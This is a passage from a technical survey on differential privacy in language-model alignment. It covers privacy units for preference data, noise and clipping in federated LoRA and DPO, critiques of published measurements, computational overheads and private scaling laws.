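In the main test, 1,800 users each gave 50 preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the resulting 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same model before preference training. With AUP-RLHF, the trained model won 63% of comparisons at ε = 8 but 39% at ε = 3, so preference training at the stricter budget made the model worse. The other per-person methods did worse than AUP-RLHF at both budgets. AUP-RLHF needed about a quarter as much noise as ordinary sampling of people at ε = 8, but slightly more at ε = 1.

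The equal-sized users were probably artificial. Wu, Liu and colleagues used the same dataset in their federated test, where the 53 real annotators had made very unequal numbers of comparisons. Hiding one person among 53 takes about 34 times as much noise, relative to everyone's combined contribution, as hiding one among 1,800. Real annotators may also disagree more than artificial users, which would make the test in step 2 harder to pass. For ordinary fine-tuning, Chua and colleagues tried the algorithm that AUP-RLHF builds on, and concluded that its assumptions could be too restrictive for real data.

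Per-person protection suits a chatbot with millions of users who each rate a few answers better than it suits a small paid team that labels thousands of pairs. Newer work on private alignment, including that of Zhao and colleagues, has mostly protected units smaller than all of one person's data.

### Who is kept from seeing what

A privacy unit limits what outputs such as the finished model reveal, but it doesn't determine who can read the original data. The table shows what each proposal hides from each of four groups. In the last column, the protection is always a limit set by ε, not complete secrecy.

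| Proposal | Annotators | Server operator | Other clients | Users of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic instructions | Real instructions | Nothing | No clients | One instruction |
| DPPrefSyn | Nothing | Nothing | No clients | One whole record |
| DP-SGD on real records | Nothing | Nothing | No clients | One whole record |
| PrivDPO | Nothing | Nothing | No clients | One preference |
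| Preferences flipped before upload | Nothing | One preference, within ε | No clients | One preference |
| AUP-RLHF | Nothing | Nothing | No clients | One person's preferences |
| Sampling people, or a limited number of records from each | Nothing | Nothing | No clients | Everything from one person |
| Federated alignment without noise | Raw data | Raw data, but not what the updates reveal | Raw data, but not what the shared model reveals | No guarantee |
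| POPri | Raw data | Raw data; the total scores are private for each device | Raw data; the synthetic text is private for each device | Everything on one device |
| Encrypted uploads to TEEs | Raw data | Raw data, if the hardware is secure | Raw data, if the hardware is secure | Everything from one device |

If randomised response flips some preferences before they reach the learner, as in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), the operator still has the prompt and both answers.

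The entries in the last column also differ greatly in how much data they protect. At ε = 1, the POPri method of Hou and colleagues limits what anyone can learn about all the data on one phone, while PrivDPO limits only what they can learn about one choice between two answers.

### Choosing a unit for a given dataset

Protecting only the preferences is enough if a company would be willing to publish the prompts and answers without them. That could be the case for summaries of public Reddit posts, but it is clearly not the case for ordinary chat logs, where the whole record needs protection.

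Whether to protect single records or whole people depends on how many records each person contributed. If almost everyone contributed one, the company can keep a single record per person, which makes the two guarantees the same with little data lost. If many people contributed more, it can train one model with each guarantee at the same ε and compare the models' answers. It should also test for leaks by holding all of some people's records out of training, because a test that holds out single records may miss a leak about someone whose other records are in the training data.

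To do any of this, the company has to know which records belong to the same person. This conflicts with another privacy measure, disconnecting chats from users' accounts before reviewers see them, as Google does. A company could instead replace each account name with a random code, but several people may share an account, and one person may have several accounts.

To protect secrets about third parties, the company would have to search for private individuals whom several users mention and remove the details about them before training. This is hardest when users describe someone without naming them.

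## What differential privacy costs in federated alignment

A developer can add differential privacy to most of the federated designs by clipping each client's update and adding noise to the sum. How much this harms the model depends mainly on how many clients take part in each round. The pool of available clients can range from ten hospitals to the millions of phones Google can draw on.

### The noise in one round

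Suppose that each of the m clients in a cohort clips its update to a length of at most C, and that the server adds up the updates and then adds noise. With a noise multiplier of z, the noise in each of the d trained parameters has a standard deviation of zC. Across all the parameters, it has a length of about zC√d. The server divides the sum by m to get the average update, so the noise in the average has a length of about

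zC√d / m

The average of the clipped updates can't be longer than C, so a round's signal is at most C. For an adapter with 4 million parameters, about the size that Ye and colleagues trained, the square root of d is 2,000. With z = 5, the noise in the sum has a length of 10,000C, however many clients take part.

| Clients in the cohort | Noise in the average | Noise in any one direction | Noise in the average if every client adds its own |
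|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000C | 0.5C | 3,200C |
| 1,000 | 10C | 0.005C | 320C |
| 100,000 | 0.1C | 0.00005C | 32C |

At this noise level, a client that joins one round has a privacy budget of about ε = 1.1, with δ = 10⁻⁶. A cohort of 100,000 phones gets this protection with little noise, but for ten hospitals the noise is a thousand times as large as the largest possible signal.

### Why training can survive more noise than signal

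With 1,000 clients, the noise is ten times as long as the largest signal, but training can still work. The noise is spread evenly over 4 million directions, while the clients' updates may largely agree on one. Along that direction, the noise is typically only 0.005C. The rest of the noise pushes the model in random directions, many of which barely affect its answers.

Signal also builds up faster than noise. If the clients' updates point in the same direction every round, the signal after T rounds has length TC, while independent noise grows with the square root of T, to 10C√T. The two are equal after 100 rounds, and after 400 the signal is twice as long as the noise.

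However, this second advantage depends on having new clients in each round. If the same 1,000 clients take part every time, z has to grow with the square root of T to keep the total ε fixed, and the noise stays ten times as long as the signal. Using 1,000 new clients in each of 400 rounds would require 400,000 clients.

Google's keyboard models show that training can work under these conditions. With the cohorts of 6,500 and the noise multiplier of 5.16 that Daly and colleagues used, the formula gives noise of about 2.5C per round for a model with 10 million parameters. The finished model contains less noise than this figure suggests because Google uses correlated noise, which partly cancels.

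### Who adds the noise

The formula assumes central noise, which the server adds once to the sum, so clients have to trust the server with their exact updates. With local noise, each client adds enough noise to hide its own update before sending it. The sum then contains separate noise vectors from the m clients, and their total is √m times as long as one of them. For 1,000 clients, the noise in the average rises from 10C to about 320C.

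Local noise hides each update from the server, and the finished model reveals less about any client than it would with central noise at the same z. But this is much more noise than a developer needs if the main goal is to protect clients from the model's users.

Secure aggregation avoids most of this trade-off. Because the server sees only the sum, each client can add noise with a standard deviation of zC/√m, and the shares combine into the same total as central noise. POPri also uses this method, called distributed noise. If a fifth of the clients fail to add their share, the total noise falls by about 11%, so the others need to add slightly more to compensate.

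This only works for contributions the server can add up. Hou and colleagues considered having devices send privatised text instead of similarity scores, but the server can't usefully sum sentences, so each device would have to add noise locally to hide its own text.

### Protecting patients instead of hospitals

Ten hospitals can avoid noise of 1,000C by protecting each patient record individually instead of each hospital's entire dataset. Suppose each hospital clips the gradients of 1,000 records separately at every step. The sum then contains 10,000 clipped gradients, and with z = 5 the noise in their average has length C. If each hospital adds all the noise its own records need, without secure aggregation, the length rises to 3.2C.

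That is often the protection a hospital wants, but it doesn't hide facts about the hospital itself, such as an outbreak of infection that appears in many records. A patient with several records also gets a weaker guarantee. And the hospitals have to communicate after every step, which requires more communication than training for several steps and then sending one update.

### Clipping and clients who differ

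Clipping biases the average update, and adding more clients doesn't remove that bias. Suppose 90 clients' updates raise a parameter by 0.5 and ten clients' updates lower it by 6. The average change is −0.15. Clipping each change to between −1 and 1 makes the average +0.35, so the parameter in the shared model moves in the wrong direction. A higher clipping limit would reduce the bias, but the noise added for privacy grows in proportion to the limit.

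Disagreement between clients also weakens the signal relative to the noise. If 70% of clients push fully in one direction and 30% in the opposite direction, the average signal is only 0.4C, while the noise is the same as if they had all agreed. Sorting clients into groups with similar preferences, as FedBiscuit does, restores the signal but shrinks the cohorts. With five groups of 200 instead of one cohort of 1,000, the noise in each group's average rises from 10C to 50C. Choosing the groups also uses some of the privacy budget.

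The personalised method of Jiang and Sarkar has a partial advantage here, because the clients' private adapters need no noise if nobody else sees them. But the shared updates cover all 82 million parameters of the base model, so by the formula the noise vector would be about 4.5 times as long as for a 4-million-parameter adapter.

Clipping may interfere more with learning when clients train longer in each round. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) tested this on genomic data. At ε = 200, the models' utility was 83–85% when clients made one or five passes over their data per round, but 79.8% with 20 passes. The paper suggests clipping as the reason for the drop. At ε = 10, the models largely failed to learn, and changing the number of passes did not fix this. These were genomic classifiers, not language models, but a small group of data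 holders aligning a language model would face the same effects of clipping and noise.

### Taking part more than once

A client uses more of its privacy budget in each round it joins. If ten hospitals all join 100 rounds with a noise multiplier of z = 5 and independent noise, the total ε for each is about 12.5. Reducing ε back to 1.1 would require a noise multiplier of 50, which would put noise of 10,000C in every average.

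The large number of phones helps here, and a developer can choose how to use them. For a fixed population and a fixed total amount of work, Daly and colleagues found that fewer, larger rounds improve the ratio of cohort size to noise. If the developer doubles the cohort and halves the number of rounds, each device takes part about as often, but the noise is divided among twice as many devices. This helps only up to a point, because a larger cohort makes each round more accurate but leaves fewer rounds in which to learn.

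### Noise in LoRA's two matrices

LoRA reduces d, and so the noise, but it introduces a new problem because the model multiplies the two noisy matrices. If N_B and N_A are the noise added to B and A, the model uses

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A

Doubling the noise doubles the two middle terms but quadruples the last one. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) compares this with adding noise directly to the full weight matrix. In its synthetic example, noise harmed LoRA less than the full matrix at low levels and more at high ones. If the noise per number has a standard deviation of s and the adapter has rank r, each entry of the last term has a standard deviation of s²√r. This exceeds s, the standard deviation when noise is added to the full matrix, once s is above 1/√r, or 0.25 for rank 16.

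*Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, 2024) proposed freezing A at its random starting values and training only B. The noise then enters only once, so the last term disappears. Averaging also becomes exact because every client multiplies its B by the same A. Each client sends half as many numbers, but the adapter can express fewer changes.

Reducing the rank is another option. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) tried ranks from 1 to 256 and found that higher ranks did better without differential privacy, while lower ranks did better with it. It also notes that Sun's method was designed for local noise, so the method's advantage may be smaller with central noise.

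Training a reward model instead of the language model would reduce the noise much further. For a linear reward model with 2,048 weights and 1,000 clients, the formula gives noise of 0.23C instead of 10C. Cho and Sun use a private reward model of this form, but leave preference data spread over devices or organisations to future work.

### A conjecture about federated DPO

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar proposed a rule in November 2026 for how many preference pairs each client needs in private federated DPO. They conjecture that the number grows as

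Õ( d_LoRA / (ε²Δ²) )

where d_LoRA is the number of adapter parameters and Δ is the smallest preference margin in the client's data. The margin is the size of the difference between the two answers' implied rewards, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. Halving ε or the margin would quadruple the data needed, and doubling the adapter's rank would double it.

At ε = 1 and a margin of 1, a rank-8 adapter on one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would need 65,536 pairs per client, leaving out constants and logarithms. At a margin of 0.5, it would need about 262,000. The largest client in the federated test with Reddit summaries had almost 13,000 comparisons. Both estimates show only how the requirement would grow, because the missing constants could change them greatly.

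The conjecture is based on an argument about DPO's gradient, which is the difference between the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar argue that this difference contains less signal relative to noise than the gradient in ordinary fine-tuning, especially early in training, when the model barely distinguishes the answers. For example, if the two gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), subtracting them cancels the large shared part and leaves (0, 2).

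This argument is incomplete because a developer can lower the clipping threshold when gradients are shorter. Reducing it from 10 to 2 in the example would cut the noise to a fifth and restore the ratio. DPO would still be harder to train privately if the remaining differences varied so much from pair to pair that they cancelled when averaged. That is plausible, since two answers to one prompt may differ mainly in details specific to that prompt, but the paper includes no measurements of this variation.

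Jiang, Liu and Sarkar leave the proof as an open problem, and the rule would need changes before anyone could prove it. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so every margin is zero and the rule requires infinite data. It also omits the number of clients, although central noise matters less as the cohort grows. The dependence on d and ε resembles the rate that Chowdhury and colleagues proved for randomly flipped labels, where the data needed grows with d/ε² when ε is small. For Cho and Sun's central reward model, the data needed to keep the privacy loss below a fixed level grows only with √d/ε. The conjecture may therefore overestimate the data needed under central noise.

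### Measurements on federated language models

The most detailed measurements come from supervised fine-tuning. In *DP-FedLoRA*, Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on machine-written instructions divided among 20 clients, with two taking part in each of 200 rounds. They tested seven federated algorithms, which differ mainly in how they correct for variation between clients or smooth the server's updates. The table shows scores without and with differential privacy at a stated ε of 25.

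| Algorithm | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | CRASS (counterfactuals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 44.6 → 42.5 | 39.0 → 38.5 | 38.1 → 22.7 |
| FedProx | 44.7 → 41.9 | 38.8 → 37.3 | 40.9 → 25.0 |
| SCAFFOLD | 43.7 → 41.9 | 39.9 → 37.7 | 29.5 → 25.0 |
| FedAvgM | 42.1 → 42.6 | 38.3 → 37.5 | 38.6 → 20.5 |
| FedAdagrad | 44.9 → 42.6 | 39.7 → 37.1 | 31.8 → 22.3 |
| FedYogi | 44.6 → 41.6 | 38.5 → 37.7 | 34.1 → 22.7 |
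| FedAdam | 45.0 → 42.4 | 38.6 → 38.6 | 36.4 → 20.5 |
| Average | 44.2 → 42.2 | 39.0 → 37.8 | 35.6 → 22.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that privacy has little effect on knowledge and reasoning but especially hurts performance on counterfactual questions. Nearly all the scores on CRASS, the counterfactual test, are multiples of 1/44, so the test probably had only 44 questions, and the average drop of 13 points is about six questions. Still, every private model did worse on it than every non-private one.

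The small losses on the other two tests may not mean that private training worked. The published algorithm clips the matrices B and A themselves to a length of 0.1, so the products from two clients can add up to a length of at most 0.02. In a separate test of the noise, Xu and colleagues report a variance of 151 at rank 32, which matches their formula for the total squared noise in one weight matrix with two clients and δ = 10⁻⁵. Noise with that variance has a length of about 12, or 600 times the largest possible signal. But it is spread over 16.8 million weights, at about 0.003 each, which the model may tolerate well.

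If the program follows the published algorithm, the shared model cannot have learned much from the clients, and its scores may mostly reflect what LLaMA could do before training. The paper doesn't report a score for that starting model, which would have settled the question. The ablations are consistent with this explanation, since a clipping length of 0.1 gave a lower training loss than 1.0, and the variance doubled each time the rank doubled.

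The stated privacy budget of ε = 25 is also too low. The server needs each client's matrices separately because it stacks them rather than summing them, so only the client's own noise protects them. A client takes part in about 20 rounds on average, and the paper does not show how the privacy losses add up across rounds. If 25 is the budget for one round, simple addition would give 500. The formula that sets the noise is proved only for ε below 1. At ε = 25, the noise it prescribes would give a true δ of about 0.008 instead of 10⁻⁵.

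*FedMentor* (2025) reports federated LoRA training on three mental-health datasets with stricter budgets. The researchers lowered ε for one dataset from 1.0 to 0.1 and left the other two unchanged. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one measure of answer quality rose from 80.3% to 82.4%, relevance fell from 64.8% to 62.7%, and the share of answers free of toxicity rose from 81% to 92%. More noise shouldn't normally improve answers, so these are probably poor measures of how much the model learned from the private data.

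### What nobody has measured for federated preferences

The small test by Jiang, Liu and Sarkar appears to be the only published experiment that adds differential privacy to federated DPO. The distributed versions scored below pooled training without privacy at every privacy budget they tried, but the results varied erratically as the budget changed. With 60 held-out pairs, chance would typically move a result by about six points.

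The noise also seems too large to have allowed much learning. The paper reports training 4,096 parameters, with each client adding its own noise. If clients added it once per round, the noise in the average was about 140 times the clipping length at a stated ε of 1, and 28 times at 5. Even that much noise would not meet the stated guarantee, because 50 rounds at ε = 1 each add up to a total ε of about 8.

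There appears to be no comparable test of federated RLHF. A useful experiment would train the same model on the same preference pairs four ways: pooled and federated, each with and without differential privacy. It would use realistic numbers of clients, state the total ε, and have people or a capable model judge newly generated answers. Without the two federated results, a developer can't tell how much quality is lost to noise and how much to differences between clients.

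### Time and memory

Adding noise to a finished update takes very little computing power. In *SafeLM*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) measured the time and memory that several safeguards add to a federated round.

| Addition to ordinary federated training | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 1.04 times | 1.00 times |
| Paillier encryption | 18.6 times | 1.12 times |
| Adversarial training | 7.0 times | 1.85 times |
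| The full system | 19.7 times | 2.35 times |

Paillier encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Its overhead looks large but manageable in the table, but the measurement covered only 35 parameters on a single processor thread. The system encrypts every number separately, so an adapter with 4 million parameters would need more than 100,000 times as many encryptions. The separate overheads of encryption and adversarial training also add up to more than the total overhead for the full system.

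The 4% figure for differential privacy is more believable, at least when the privacy unit is a client, because clipping a client's update requires knowing only its length. A hospital that protects individual patients would need much more computation, since it would have to compute a separate gradient for every record.

Mohammad and Bayazıt's figures on quality are less useful, partly because the data came from a collection of network attacks, not conversations. Their DP-SGD baseline at ε = 1 reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 98.2% without privacy. Another of their tables lists the private model as reaching 98% after 341 rounds, which contradicts its final accuracy of 93.8%.

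### What scaling laws add

Larger models usually learn more from the same data, but this is less true under differential privacy. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words. They measured how the loss depends on model size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio (the noise multiplier divided by the batch size). This ratio is the z/m in the formula for the average update, except that m counts people instead of clients.

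They found that the best model for a given amount of computing power is usually at least ten times smaller with privacy than without. For a large training run of 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. More computing power also eventually stopped helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Lowering it further would have required data from more people or a looser privacy budget.

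McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people at ε of about 10 to train a billion-parameter model well. Loosening the privacy budget alone doesn't solve the problem, because even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best balance between model size and training data was closer to the best balance at ε = 1 than to the one without privacy.

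*VaultGemma* (2025) applied such scaling laws. Google trained what was then the largest open-weight language model to be trained from the start with differential privacy. Tests found no memorised training text, but the model performed worse than comparable models trained without differential privacy.

These results come from training models from scratch on pooled data, and McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning an open question. Alignment starts from a model that already writes well, so it should need far fewer people. The relationship between noise, privacy budget and batch size still applies, because it follows from the privacy accounting alone. Increasing the privacy budget or the number of people brings diminishing returns unless the batch also grows. The ten hospitals in the first example have a noise-batch ratio of 0.5, which is 32 times the highest value McKenna and colleagues tested.

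### Comparing the main methods

The table gives one or two results for each method. Where possible, it compares private training with the same training without noise.

| Method | ε | Privacy unit | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic instructions, Yu and colleagues | 5.98 | One instruction | 1.1 points of win rate, compared with real instructions |
| DPPrefSyn, Gao and Yang | 2 | One whole record | 1 point of win rate on Anthropic-HH |
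| Private RLHF, Wu, Inan and colleagues | 4 | One record | 43% of the reward gained from PPO with GPT-2 Large |
| Private DPO, Chen and colleagues | 3 | One whole record | None measured |
| Private DPO, Jiang and colleagues | 16 | One whole record | 9 points of accuracy on Anthropic-HH |
| PrivDPO, Jiang and colleagues | 1 | One preference | 1.2 points of accuracy on Anthropic-HH |
| RLHF with randomised labels, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* | 0.1 | One preference | Score of 0.530, compared with 0.607 at ε = 2 |
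| AUP-RLHF | 8 | One person's preferences | Unknown; 63% win rate against the starting model |
| POPri, Hou and colleagues | 1 | Everything on one device | 3.6 points of next-word accuracy on bioRxiv, compared with pooled real texts |
| Gboard with TEEs, Daly and colleagues | About 4.2 | Everything from one device | None against the previous private model |
| DP-FedLoRA, Xu and colleagues | 25, apparently per round | One training example | 2 points on MMLU, 1 on BBH, 13 on CRASS |
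| Federated DPO, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar | 0.5 to 5, per release | Not clearly stated | No reliable estimate |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because they measure different things (win rate, accuracy and knowledge test scores) and have different baselines. DPPrefSyn, for instance, loses little when Gao and Yang add noise, but much of its quality comes from the public generator.

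The same ε can also give different protection, because the privacy units differ. PrivDPO and POPri both have a row at ε = 1, but PrivDPO's ε covers a single preference, while POPri's covers everything one person contributes. To match POPri's protection for someone who contributes 20 preferences, PrivDPO would need ε = 0.05 for each one. Randomised response would then report the true choice only 51% of the time, so the 1.2-point loss in the table would no longer apply.

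The budgets also cover different amounts of training. Yu and colleagues' budget of 5.98 covers every step that used the private instructions, while the stated budgets for DP-FedLoRA and federated DPO appear to cover a single release. The allowance δ also varies, from zero for PrivDPO to one divided by the number of records for DPPrefSyn.

Two methods with the same ε, δ and privacy unit can protect people from different parties, because central noise alone does not stop the server from reading each client's update.
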